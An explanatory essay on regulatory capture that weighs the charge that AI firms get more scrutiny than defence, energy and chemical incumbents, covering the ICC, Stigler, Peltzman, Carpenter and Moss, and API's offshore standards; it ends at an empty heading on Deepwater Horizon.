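# Regulatory capture in established industries and the scrutiny of newcomer technology firms

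## Established industries, newcomer firms and the charge of a double standard

Regulatory capture occurs, roughly, when an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Scholars developed the idea by studying old industries such as railways and trucking, and most of the familiar examples since then, notably weapons makers and oil companies, have also come from old industries. More recently, critics have accused companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) of regulatory capture. For example, Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reported critics' warnings that the push for AI safety rules is meant to sideline American companies that favour open-source models, which outsiders can download and adapt.

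Some defenders of the AI firms allege a double standard, arguing that defence contractors, energy companies and chemical makers have courted government for decades by much the same methods and drawn far less criticism. They may be right, but the charge combines claims about what old industries do, what new firms do, how much critical attention each attracts and whether any difference in attention makes sense. Assessing those claims requires some knowledge of who the parties are and how government deals with them.

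### Regulators, trade associations, lobbying and the revolving door

A regulator is a public body with legal power over how businesses operate. Congress created the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 as an independent agency to keep civilian uses of radioactive material safe. Its staff license and inspect commercial nuclear power plants and enforce the rules.

A trade association is a body that competing firms fund to act for their industry. Although these firms compete for orders, they share an interest in the rules that bind them all. The American Chemistry Council's *Celebrating 150 Years* traces the council back to 1872, when it was called the Manufacturing Chemist Association, and puts its current membership at more than 190 companies. The council describes itself to prospective members as the "collective voice" of chemical manufacturing, and its existing members as "your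 customers, suppliers and competitors".

Much of what such a body does is lobbying. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines lobbying as the lawful attempt to influence public policies and regulations, at any stage from their design to their evaluation. The word "lawful" excludes bribery. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024) also counts efforts to sway officials through the media or the general public. It calls lobbying a legitimate way to take part in public decisions and a source of useful data, but warns that it can lead to undue influence where it lacks transparency or only a few interests take part, for instance through covert or misleading evidence.

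The American Chemistry Council's *Lobbying Report* (2026), a federally required disclosure dated 20 July, illustrates routine lobbying by an established industry. Under chemicals, it lists three bills on PFAS (a family of long-lasting industrial compounds), the government's method of evaluating risk under the main toxic-substances law, and a draft bill on that law's fees. Five named lobbyists raised these subjects with both houses of Congress, the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace safety agency. Other headings cover taxes, railway safety, the farm bill and the annual defence bill. The form documents the lobbying but omits the positions the lobbyists took, so it is poor evidence of their influence.

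The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Defense Industry's Revolving Door* uses the phrase "revolving door" for the movement of staff from government into the industries they dealt with, and sometimes back again. The standard American example comes from *Post-Government Employment Restrictions*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that in 2019, 14 large defence contractors employed 1,718 people who had left the Department of Defense since 2014 after serving as senior officials or in acquisition (purchasing). About 100,000 such officials left in those years, so fewer than 2% were working for the 14 firms. The worry is less about numbers than about conflicts of interest, and the law already bars former officials from ever trying to influence their old agency on a project they worked on there. Some governments add a cooling-off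 period, a fixed time during which former officials face limits on what they may do.

### How government meets the three established industries

In defence, the government is primarily the industry's customer. Hartung and Semler (2025), in *Profits of War*, calculated that the Pentagon awarded private firms $2.4 trillion in contracts from 2020 to 2024, about 54% of its discretionary spending, up from an average of 41% in the 1990s. Roughly a third of the money, $771 billion, went to five companies: Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. Hartung and Semler are critics of American military spending, but they based their figures on federal contract and budget data.

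The dependence looks even heavier from the seller's side. Lockheed Martin reported in its *Form 10-K*, its annual report for investors, that the US government accounted for 72% of its 2025 sales. The F-35 fighter alone brought in 27% of all sales.

The Pentagon imposes rules on these firms as a large buyer, somewhat differently from the way the NRC regulates a power station. Contractors must certify their cost data in some negotiations, follow special accounting practices and accept that the government can end a contract at its convenience. They also have some unusual advantages. The government allows Lockheed Martin to count nearly all its environmental costs when the two sides set prices, and the company tells investors that it generally expects to be "well positioned as the incumbent on existing programs". An incumbent here means a firm or industry long established both in its market and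 in its dealings with government.

Energy companies need the government's permission to operate, and the government then inspects them. The NRC does both jobs for nuclear plants. Offshore oil and gas is more complicated because the federal government also controls the seabed. The Department of the Interior leases it out, collects royalties and checks the safety of the rigs. From 1982 a single office, the Minerals Management Service, handled all of this. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and caused a huge oil spill. The department then broke up the office, partly because the staff who regulated drilling worked alongside the staff who collected the revenue from it. By late 2011 separate offices handled leasing, safety and royalties.

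An order of 10 July 2026, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, put offshore leasing and safety back under one agency, which now has charge of nearly 2,000 leases and nearly 1,300 offshore structures. Royalty collection remains separate. The department argues that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed companies' operational failures rather than the structure of the old office, that the safety rules it wrote afterwards remain in force, and that the two bureaus duplicated each other's work. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that Democrats and environmentalists said the merger reverses key reforms, and that people who had investigated offshore regulation around the time of the spill cautioned that it could harm safety and environmental oversight.

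Chemical makers need the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to judge whether their new substances are safe. EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* describes the process. A company that wants to make a new chemical sends EPA a notice and, with a few exceptions, may not begin production until EPA has ruled. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk to health or the environment, it must act to protect against that risk, and it may not consider costs in judging the risk. If it lacks the information to judge, it must issue an order that limits or forbids the chemical, and it may require tests. If it finds that an unreasonable risk is unlikely, the company can go ahead.

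EPA has 90 days to complete its review. If it misses the deadline, it normally refunds the fee, but the company still has to wait for a ruling before it can start. Some categories have an easier route, including many chemicals produced in volumes of 10,000 kilograms a year or less, though PFAS cannot use it. For chemicals already in commerce, EPA chooses which to prioritize, evaluates their risks and must restrict any use it finds unreasonably dangerous, with measures that range from labels to an outright ban.

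### The newcomers

A newcomer is a firm of any size that is new to a market or to dealing with government. The double-standard charge mostly concerns frontier AI firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They supply businesses and the general public, but AI firms also increasingly contract with military and government clients, according to *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, a critical analysis by the campaign group Privacy International.

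That brings them closer to younger defence technology companies, which sell to the Pentagon as Lockheed Martin does but come from the technology industry. Hartung and Semler describe three. SpaceX launches most American military satellites. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has a $618 million Army contract for a data platform that uses AI and another worth $480 million for Project Maven, a targeting system. Anduril makes drones and anti-drone systems, and won a $642 million award to supply the Marines with anti-drone systems.

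As of 2024 none of the three was among the top Pentagon contractors, though Hartung and Semler expected that to change within several years. The change has begun, with Anduril and Palantir entering the world's top 100 arms makers in 2025 and growing faster than any other company on the list, according to the latest Stockholm International Peace Research Institute ranking, covered in Al-Monitor's *US AI giants join top arms makers amid record sales* (2026).

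Newcomers are therefore not necessarily small. Jeans and Wang (2026), in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*, put Anduril in the same range as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Lockheed Martin shares held by outside investors were worth about $106.5 billion in mid-2025. Google was one of the world's richest companies well before anyone spoke of frontier AI.

A company's age is also a poor guide to whether it is established or a newcomer. Lockheed Martin was formed only in 1995, when Lockheed Corporation and Martin Marietta merged. Microsoft, which Hartung and Semler count among the big technology companies now winning major Pentagon contracts, was founded in 1975, a year before Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act. It is new to some markets and long established in others, so an argument about it can depend heavily on which markets the writer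 has in mind.

Newcomers also have political allies. Hartung and Semler argue that the military technology firms have outsized influence in the Trump administration. They point to Elon Musk of SpaceX, who was in effect head of the Department of Government Efficiency, and to Vice President J.D. Vance's close ties to Peter Thiel, a founder of Palantir. Any sympathy for the double-standard charge therefore cannot rest on the idea that newcomers are struggling start-ups facing giants.

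### The argument in four premises

The charge is easy to make in passing and harder to pin down. Put as an argument, it runs like this:

1. Incumbents in defence, energy and chemicals seek influence over government by certain means, such as lobbying, trade associations, ties to universities and the hiring of former officials.
2. AI firms do relevantly similar things.
3. AI firms receive more scrutiny for doing them.
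4. No relevant difference between AI firms and incumbents justifies the gap.

Conclusion: the gap in scrutiny is unfair.

The argument relies on the principle that like cases deserve like treatment to connect its premises to its conclusion, and few people would dispute that principle. If the argument has a flaw, it is in the premises, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

The claim about incumbents would fail if the listed methods were rarer than critics suppose. The claim of similarity could fail even if every firm on both sides employed lobbyists, because lobbying to weaken a rule is different from lobbying for a rule that smaller rivals cannot meet. That claim depends heavily on what "relevantly similar" means, so anyone who uses the phrase should explain which similarities count.

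"Scrutiny" is also ambiguous. It means critical attention to a firm, which may come as press coverage, public distrust, legislative inquiry, binding rules, penalties or lawsuits. A technology firm might attract more newspaper stories than a chemical maker yet face no regulator with anything like the EPA's power to hold a product back from the market, in which case neither clearly receives more scrutiny overall. Rankings could also differ depending on whether attention is measured per company, per dollar of lobbying or per unit of likely harm.

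Even if the defenders are right that AI firms behave much as incumbents do and are watched more closely, there might be a good reason for the difference. Perhaps a product whose dangers nobody has yet measured needs closer attention than one with a long record, or perhaps a long record of harm is the better reason to scrutinise a product closely. If such a reason holds, the defenders have drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate facts.

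Even if the argument is sound, its four premises do not establish whether people should scrutinise newcomers less or incumbents more. Similarly, a driver whom the police stop for speeding while others race past has a fair grievance, but the unequal treatment does not show that speeding is harmless.

Critics of the AI firms draw the same comparison with established industries, but they see the likeness as a reason to distrust the newer firms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares technology companies' funding of academic research to the fossil-fuel companies' long relationship with Hollywood, where firms such as Shell and BP were involved in films about prospecting for oil. Hartung and Semler treat the political influence of military technology companies as the latest part of a long pattern among weapons contractors, and they want a debate about defence strategy that neither group's money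 distorts.

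## What regulatory capture is and how it can be shown

Critics and defenders of the AI firms both use the word "capture", usually without saying what evidence would show that it had happened. The idea has a long history in American political science and economics. The scholars who now use it most carefully require much more evidence than those who made it famous.

### The railroad commission

Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to stop railroads abusing their monopoly power. Farmers and commercial shippers had pushed for it because railroads charged them high and discriminatory rates. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railroad president to make use of the commission rather than seek repeal of the law that created it. Olney argued that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while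 supervising almost nothing, and that as it aged it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things".

The letter records a prediction by one lawyer with a stake in the matter, and it doesn't show how the commission went on to behave. Writers have quoted it ever since as evidence that railroads captured the first national regulators, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it proves much less.

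Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC* ("marasmus" is a medical term for wasting away), offered evidence about the commission itself. He starts from the fact that an agency needs more political support than opposition to keep its powers and budget. Until the First World War, the ICC drew that support from farmers, shippers and the public, against the railroads and the courts. After the war, farmers lost political influence as cities grew, and shippers lost interest because the commission had already ended the worst abuses. The railroads, meanwhile, had decided to accept regulation, and the commission turned to them for support, a shift that does not require bribery.

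Huntington's best evidence concerns the railroads' competitors. In the mid-1930s barge operators filed complaints about how far joint rail-and-barge rates should undercut all-rail rates. The commission did not decide them until July 1948, and the delay helped the railroads. In 1950 the bureau responsible for water carriers had 21 employees, about one per cent of the commission's staff, and it also had other duties. Huntington also collected the railroads' lavish praise of the commission, but this is weaker evidence because firms may praise a regulator for being fair.

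Huntington thought the alliance was ruining the commission too. It had alienated other transport industries and other government agencies, and the commission was disregarding Congress's 1940 instruction to regulate all forms of transport impartially. The Supreme Court had upheld about 93% of the commission's contested decisions from 1936 to 1940, but only 74% from 1946 to 1950. Huntington wanted to move the commission's regulatory functions into the Department of Commerce, a proposal he later defended against critics in *The ICC Re-Examined*.

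Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, generalized this kind of history into a "life cycle" in which a commission starts with reforming energy, loses the public's attention and ends up protecting the industry. However, a commission's age may not be what causes capture. Weingast (1978) tested the life cycle against a model in which producers dominate an agency once a mass group of voters stops rewarding politicians over the issue. In that model, a captured agency can recover if voters start rewarding politicians over the issue again.

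Six years after his book, Bernstein himself observed in *The Regulatory Process* that the claim that industries capture their regulators was believed partly because it had been repeated, and that scholars had rarely published in-depth studies of it.

### Stigler and the arithmetic of small losses

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler treated regulation as a product that industries want and political parties supply in return for votes and resources. He argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, and that the rules then operate mainly for its benefit. On this view, nothing had gone wrong when the Interstate Commerce Commission favoured railroads, and Stigler compared criticising it for doing so to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George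 J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but most later writing on capture starts from his work.

Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitutes or encourage complementary products, and price-fixing. Cash subsidies are often a poor choice because they attract new firms that take a share, which is how he explained oil companies' preference for import quotas. Barriers to entry avoid this problem by keeping new firms out. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. The original theory was therefore largely about incumbents using the law against newcomers.

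Why would a democracy tolerate regulatory capture? Suppose a rule lets five firms raise their prices. Each firm gains $20 million a year, and each of 100 million buyers loses $1.50.

| | Number | Gain or loss each | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firms | 5 | +$20 million | +$100 million |
| Buyers | 100 million | −$1.50 | −$150 million |
| Everyone | | | −$50 million |

The public loses more than the firms gain, and the rule would fail in a direct and informed vote. But a buyer who spent an hour learning about the rule and writing to a legislator would save only $1.50, even if the letter were certain to work, so most buyers will sensibly never learn that the rule exists. Each firm can easily justify spending $2 million to protect $20 million, and five firms can meet in one room to agree on it. Buyers could match the firms' combined $10 million with ten cents each, but collecting ten cents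 from 100 million people would probably cost more than it raised, and anyone who refused to pay would still get the lower price.

A legislator who votes against the firms therefore angers a few determined opponents and wins little gratitude from anyone else. But if the losers were concentrated too, with the same $150 million falling on three large manufacturers who bought the product, they would hire lobbyists of their own. Stigler allowed for this, and said that large industries do not always get what they want. He noted that small firms tend to do better in politics than in the market. Under the oil import scheme of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%.

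His main statistical test examined the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railroads. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, since trucks competed with railroads mostly over short distances. He found all three patterns, and together the three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. More pointed evidence came from Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but half that if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

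### Peltzman's model

Sam Peltzman, Stigler's former doctoral student, showed in 1976 why an industry with enough influence would not get whatever price it liked, although Stigler's theory seems to imply that it would. In Peltzman's model, the regulator sets a price *p* to maximise political support, M(p, π), where π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers resent paying more, and rises with profit, because prosperous firms reward the officials who helped them.

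Profit depends on the price, so π = f(p). It grows as the price goes up, peaks at the monopoly price (the one a single unregulated seller would choose) and then declines as too many customers stop buying. The regulator should keep raising the price until the support a further small increase would win from the industry exactly equals the support it would lose among consumers:

∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) × f′(p) = 0

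which rearranges to

f′(p) = −(∂M/∂p) ÷ (∂M/∂π)

Here ∂M/∂p, the effect of price on support, is negative, and ∂M/∂π, the effect of profit on support, is positive, so the right-hand side is positive. The slope of the profit curve, f′(p), is therefore positive at the chosen price, and profit is still rising there. Since the slope is zero at the monopoly price, the regulator's price must be lower than the monopoly price.

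The profit curve is nearly flat around the monopoly price, so a small price cut barely reduces the firms' profit, while consumers still notice it. Say a product costs $2 to make and buyers take 10 − p units at a price of p dollars. Profit is (p − 2)(10 − p), which peaks at $16 when the price is $6. If each dollar of profit brings the regulator one unit of support and each dollar on the price loses two, the regulator's best price is $5. Compared with the $6 price, profit falls only to $15, while support rises from 4 to 5. If consumers grow angrier, so that each dollar on the price loses six units, the regulator's best price drops to $3.

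So an industry can have real influence over its regulator and still complain, truthfully, that the regulator is holding its prices down. Neither the complaint nor a price below the monopoly level shows that the regulator is independent. But the model assumes that officials care only about support, and Carrigan and Coglianese mention the common objection that many officials believe in their agency's mission.

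### A definition that can fail

Stigler and Peltzman explained why regulatory capture might happen, and Carpenter and Moss wanted a definition that could be used to check whether it had. They say capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen in the law itself or in the way officials apply it. Carpenter and Moss use "industry" for convenience, and accept that a trade union or an activist group could also capture regulation.

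One requirement for showing capture is a defensible model of the public interest. Carpenter and Moss insist that the model be "defeasible", meaning that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong. They do not choose between the main candidates, such as what democratic majorities repeatedly vote for or what a cost-benefit analysis recommends. The claim that the public interest required a stricter rule is only an assertion until someone says how strict, and why. In an essay for ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter gives tobacco as a case where abundant evidence of harm could support such a model.

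The accuser must also show a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's. This takes a comparison, perhaps with the statute, earlier enforcement or a similar market under different rules. One favourable decision is not enough, because the definition requires a consistent or repeated pattern.

The last requirement is that the industry knowingly pushed for the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. This requirement matters because an industry can also profit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake or as a by-product of a policy that serves everyone.

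The case of the Civil Aeronautics Board shows how hard it is to prove capture. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection of essays by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Susan Dudley recalls that flights between states, which the board regulated, cost far more per passenger mile than flights within a state, which it did not. This is good evidence that the policy failed consumers. At a Senate hearing in 1975, a Justice Department official also said that regulatory agencies had generally favoured the firms they were supposed to regulate. Carpenter and Moss think this is probably the closest any American case comes to meeting their standard, but they still find proof of the airlines' intent and action elusive.

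Carpenter and Moss's test may be too strict, since even its best example does not clearly pass. Firms have little reason to write down a plan to defeat the public interest. Carpenter and Moss concede that they may miss some real cases, but they accept that risk because they think false accusations are currently far more common. Their standard suits a scholar deciding what has been proved, though a legislator deciding whether to tighten a lobbying rule could reasonably act on less evidence. Under either standard, failure to prove capture does not show that a regulator is independent.

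### Degrees and kinds of capture

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree, whereas Stigler's followers often wrote as if an agency were either captured or not. They call capture strong when it leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak when it reduces the benefit of regulation but leaves some. Suppose a safety rule would be worth $500 million a year to the public if officials applied it as Congress intended. If industry pressure cuts that to $300 million, the capture is weak. If the industry changes the rule so that it costs the public $100 million a year more than it is worth, the capture is strong.

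The distinction depends on results, so capture counts as weak if the public still benefits overall, even when officials are entirely devoted to the industry. Abolishing a weakly captured rule would lose the remaining $300 million, whereas it may be right to abolish a strongly captured one or replace it with a completely new system.

Stigler mostly had in mind capture that produces rules to keep competitors out. Capture can also weaken rules or their enforcement, which is called corrosive capture. Carpenter and Moss argue that most complaints in recent decades have been of this second kind, including those about the offshore drilling regulator after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. They also cite rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which federal regulators exempted national banks and federal savings institutions from state mortgage laws, which they present as a plausible but unproven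 case of corrosive capture. Deregulation is the usual remedy for Stigler's kind of capture, but it would remove the rules that corrosive capture had already weakened.

The effect of capture on newcomers depends on whether it tightens or loosens the rules. A licensing rule that incumbents have shaped to exclude rivals directly threatens newcomers, while a weaker safety rule may save every firm in the market money while harming the public. A newcomer harmed by the first kind of rule can still benefit from the second, or even shape it.

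Information capture and cultural capture are ways an industry gains influence, and either could lead to entry barriers or to corrosion. In information capture, the industry controls or floods the evidence a regulator works from. A manufacturer usually knows more than the government about its own costs and hazards. It might hold back an unfavourable test, or overwhelm a regulator's small staff with thousands of pages of technical comments. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, describes "epistemic capture", in which regulators hold false or incomplete beliefs although nobody has threatened or bribed them.

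Cultural capture occurs when an industry gains influence because regulators share its background, contacts or assumptions. Officials who deal with the same firms every week may come to see problems as the firms do, possibly without noticing. Carpenter and Moss suspect that cultural capture works better for loosening rules than for building barriers to entry, since almost every firm can agree on lower costs, while a barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

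They nevertheless hold cultural capture to the same standard as other kinds. If officials came to trust markets more because the intellectual climate changed, that counts as capture only if firms deliberately worked to bring about the change and the public suffered. A regulator's earlier career in the industry is therefore a reason to look for cultural capture, but is not enough to establish it. The definition is probably hardest to apply here, because there is rarely a record of who introduced a shared assumption.

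### Corruption, lobbying and failure

People often say "capture" when they mean a related problem, such as corruption. Corruption involves the abuse of office for private gain, as when an inspector takes money to pass one unsafe rig. The rest of the inspection system may carry on much as before. An agency can also favour an industry without any corruption. Huntington criticised the ICC but credited it with "an enviable reputation for honesty".

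Ordinary lobbying is not capture either, since it may fail or even improve a rule. A critic who uses a disclosure like the American Chemistry Council's to allege capture would need to show what the council asked for, what changed as a result and how the change harmed the public.

Regulatory failure is broader still, because regulators can also fail when they lack money, staff, legal powers or knowledge, or when they make an honest mistake. After a disaster, investigators cannot tell from the damage alone whether the agency was captured or failed for one of these other reasons.

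Bernstein was right that agreement and cordial relations between a regulator and an industry are also weak evidence of capture. He suggested that their interests often coincide in safety regulation, because no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine. He may have been too generous, since a firm can want a safe reactor and still prefer to spend less on safety than the public would choose.

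### Who benefits, and who intended it

The most common mistake in this field is to conclude that whoever gains from a rule arranged it. Stigler recommended something close to this in 1975, when he wrote that a policy's announced goals may have little to do with its effects, and that researchers should deduce what its makers intended from what it does.

The economist Roger Noll saw that capture theory risked becoming a tautology. Every regulation redistributes income and so creates winners, and some organisation will usually represent them. A search for such winners is, in his words, "virtually certain to succeed". A researcher can say that producers captured a rule if it raises prices, or that a consumer group did if it lowers them. Used this way, the theory fits any result and therefore explains none of them.

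A study of cotton dust shows how the mistake happens. Large textile firms had complied with the federal limits on dust in their mills and had stopped asking for changes. The economist Kip Viscusi presumed in 1992 that they now liked the rule because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss point out that the rule might have lasted because American law is hard to change, because of inertia, or because the public supported it. Carpenter has also shown mathematically that even a neutral regulator can favour older firms because it has more data on them.

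Stigler's own truck study has the same weakness. Carrigan and Coglianese describe the rival explanation that states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people per square mile. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people on emptier roads, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. Stigler's other test, on occupational licensing, gave results that he himself called "not robust". The Texas and Louisiana rules are harder to explain as safety measures, since it is difficult to see why a truck should become more dangerous when it serves a second railway station, but they come from only two states.

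### What survived of Stigler's theory

Stigler's theory also failed to predict several events in the history of U.S. regulation. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, removing much of the protection that incumbents were supposed to have acquired. At about the same time, it adopted extensive environmental and safety rules that industry opposed. According to Carpenter, drug makers had also fought the laws of 1938 and 1962 that raised the cost of entering their business, although the established companies stood to benefit most.

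Sunstein goes further and calls Stigler's general claim false. He lists rules he worked on in government, including a 2014 requirement for rear-view cameras in new cars. Car makers strenuously opposed it, and officials expected it to cost more than $600 million a year. In his experience, regulators mostly issued rules because they thought the benefits would exceed the costs. The camera rule is a fair counterexample to any claim that industries always acquire their regulation. His testimony about motives is weaker evidence, because a regulator under cultural capture would also sincerely believe the rules were good.

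Peltzman's experience in government supports both sides. In 1971 he worked on a plan to deregulate trucks and railroads. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the shippers who would have gained hardly lobbied at all, as Stigler's theory predicts. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, warned that the truckers were frightening his members, and the plan died. By 1975 Ford was president and wanted a deregulation bill within 18 months. Within five years the entire 1971 plan had become law.

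Peltzman argues that the old system had become too hard to defend because inflation made falling prices politically valuable and Congress was spending billions on a bankrupt railroad. He concludes that capture theory is poor at predicting when regulation will begin or end. It is better at explaining what happens in between, when an industry that may have fought a new agency starts trying to influence how the agency works.

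Stigler's defenders can therefore give up the claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" and keep most of what was useful in his theory. Peltzman, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, later called the captured regulator of 1971 "overstated but highly provocative" and said Stigler's lasting achievement was how he framed the question. Many economists had assumed that regulation existed to correct market failures. After Stigler, they had to ask whom it served and produce evidence. Dudley credits his insights with contributing to deregulation, the development his theory had most trouble explaining.

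Carpenter agrees that Stigler's errors were productive, but he now doubts whether "capture" is worth keeping as a term, because critics apply it so easily to any outcome they dislike. Those who do keep it can at least ask the following of any particular charge:

1. Which rules or decisions does the charge concern, and do they form a pattern?
2. What would the public interest have required, and what evidence could prove that view wrong?
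3. Compared with what did policy move away from the public interest and towards the industry's?
4. What did the firms do to bring this about, and what shows that they meant to?
5. Could their efforts have caused an appreciable part of the change, or would inertia, error, a lack of resources or public opinion explain it as well?
6. Is the public still better off than it would be with no regulation, and did the firms weaken the rules or use them to keep competitors out?

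## Trade associations, their publications and the standards they write

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the main trade association for American oil and gas, has about 600 members, according to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023). They range from global oil companies to small service firms, and many compete with one another. Five firms can meet and agree to split the cost of lobbying, but it isn't obvious why all of API's members would pay for a common body.

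### Why rivals pay

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that firms, like consumers, can gain from a campaign that others pay for. Economists call this free riding. Suppose 50 firms would each save $1 million a year if the government dropped a rule, and a campaign against the rule would cost $5 million. An equal share would be $100,000, far less than each firm would save. But a firm that doesn't contribute keeps its $100,000 and still saves the $1 million if the campaign succeeds, and if all 50 firms hold back for this reason, the campaign won't happen.

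Olson answered that associations also supply some services only to members. Say the association compiles monthly sales figures that are worth $150,000 a year to each firm and cost $20,000 per member to produce. It can charge dues of $120,000, and every firm will join for the figures alone. That leaves $100,000 per member, or $5 million in all, to spend on lobbying. But a publisher with no lobbyists to pay could sell similar figures for less. The association has some protection, since firms may give it data that they would not give to an outsider.

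A very large firm may pay even without such services. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), give the example of Du Pont, which had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it could gain from improving that reputation even if other firms contributed nothing. They add that tests of Olson's theory have produced conflicting results.

### Origins in acid, oil and munitions

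The American Chemistry Council began in 1872 with a handful of sulphuric acid producers. King and Lenox write that its original purpose was to protect its members from harmful government regulation. The oil and munitions associations came later and grew out of cooperation with the government.

During the First World War, the War Industries Board, which coordinated American war production, wanted a single body to deal with in each industry. The US Chamber of Commerce helped firms form war service committees, often from existing trade associations. Oil companies had such a committee, and in 1919 they founded API to continue the cooperation in peacetime. The same year, people who had worked on wartime munitions founded the Army Ordnance Association to keep arms makers and the army in contact. Its magazine, *Army Ordnance*, began in 1920. After several name changes and a merger in 1997, the association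 became the National Defense Industrial Association, which publishes the magazine as *National Defense*.

Established industries gained some of their access to government because the government invited it. Herbert Hoover, secretary of commerce from 1921 to 1928, encouraged trade associations to gather statistics and standardise products, which he thought would reduce waste. But rivals who share information can also fix prices, and in 1921 the Supreme Court condemned a scheme in which hardwood producers exchanged detailed reports on prices and output. Four years later it allowed flooring manufacturers to circulate average costs and past prices, because nobody had shown that they had agreed on what to charge.

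### Four kinds of publication

Associations publish statistics, technical standards, magazines and commissioned studies, and these help an industry's standing in different ways.

Trade associations publish statistics that are useful even to people who may not share their politics. The American Petroleum Institute (API) has published weekly oil figures since the 1920s, and oil traders still watch its estimate of crude stocks, which usually comes out a day before the government's. An official who relies on such figures has a practical reason to stay on good terms with the association that produces them.

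Technical standards have a more direct effect, because firms build to them. API set up a standards department in 1923 and issued its first standard, on the threads of drill pipe, a year later. A common thread lets pipe from one maker fit pipe from another. Delimatsis and colleagues count nearly 700 API standards and recommended practices since then, and report that national regulators use them more than any other standards in the industry.

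A trade magazine such as *National Defense* has less authority, but it reaches both military buyers and their suppliers. Its coverage can keep officials aware of a procurement problem for months without anyone making a formal request.

Trade associations commission studies that supply numbers for political arguments. The accounting firm PwC calculated for the American Petroleum Institute (API) that oil and gas supported 11.3 million American jobs in 2019. That total includes jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on workers' spending, so it is far larger than the number the industry itself employs. Associations also pay for scientific research, where who funded the work matters more.

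### From an industry committee to binding law

An American agency can turn a private standard into law by citing it in a regulation instead of reprinting it, which is called incorporation by reference. A 1966 law permits this if the document is reasonably available to the people it affects and the agency has approval from the Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules. The agency must normally still propose the rule and invite comments. It cites a particular edition, so an association can't change the law simply by revising its standard. Since 1996 Congress has also told agencies to use standards from private bodies where practical.

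The American Petroleum Institute's (API) Recommended Practice 75 took 17 years to go from a voluntary standard to a federal requirement. In 1991 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the offshore regulator, began work on a rule that would require each offshore operator to adopt a safety and environmental management programme. Operators would have to identify their own hazards and plan how to control them, as well as follow detailed equipment rules. API asked MMS to wait while it wrote its own standard. MMS agreed and joined the industry committee that wrote it.

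API published the practice in May 1993 as guidance that companies could ignore. The first edition did not cover drilling rigs, according to the official investigation quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report*. MMS encouraged companies to use the practice voluntarily for years, then moved in 2006 and 2009 towards requiring a management system. API objected that the industry had an admirable safety record, that flexible voluntary programmes suited each company's culture better, and that a detailed written plan would not ensure better performance.

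The Deepwater Horizon exploded while that rule was pending. In October 2010 the government required every operator in federal waters to have a management system that met or exceeded the 2004 edition of Recommended Practice 75. The government could now, for the first time, penalise a company for ignoring what an API committee had written. A 2013 amendment added four requirements that the practice lacked, including workers' authority to stop a dangerous job.

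Offshore regulators routinely adopted standards written by the industry. *U.S. Agency Lets Oil Industry Write Offshore Drilling Rules*, a press report recirculated by the Society of Environmental Journalists, counted nearly 100 API standards in the offshore regulations at the time of the spill. Regulators have good reasons to borrow these standards, since the industry has most of the engineers. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, note that agency experts sit on the standards committees and that agencies often add requirements after outside studies and public comment.

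However, the public has less access to the process than the industry does. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticised a later revision of the drilling rules in *Interior's Rollback Includes Surprise Gift to Oil Industry* because it adopted some API standards that the government had not put forward for comment. API also owns the copyright in its standards, so a private lobbying group can own part of the text of the law.

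### Deepwater Horizon and the charge of capture

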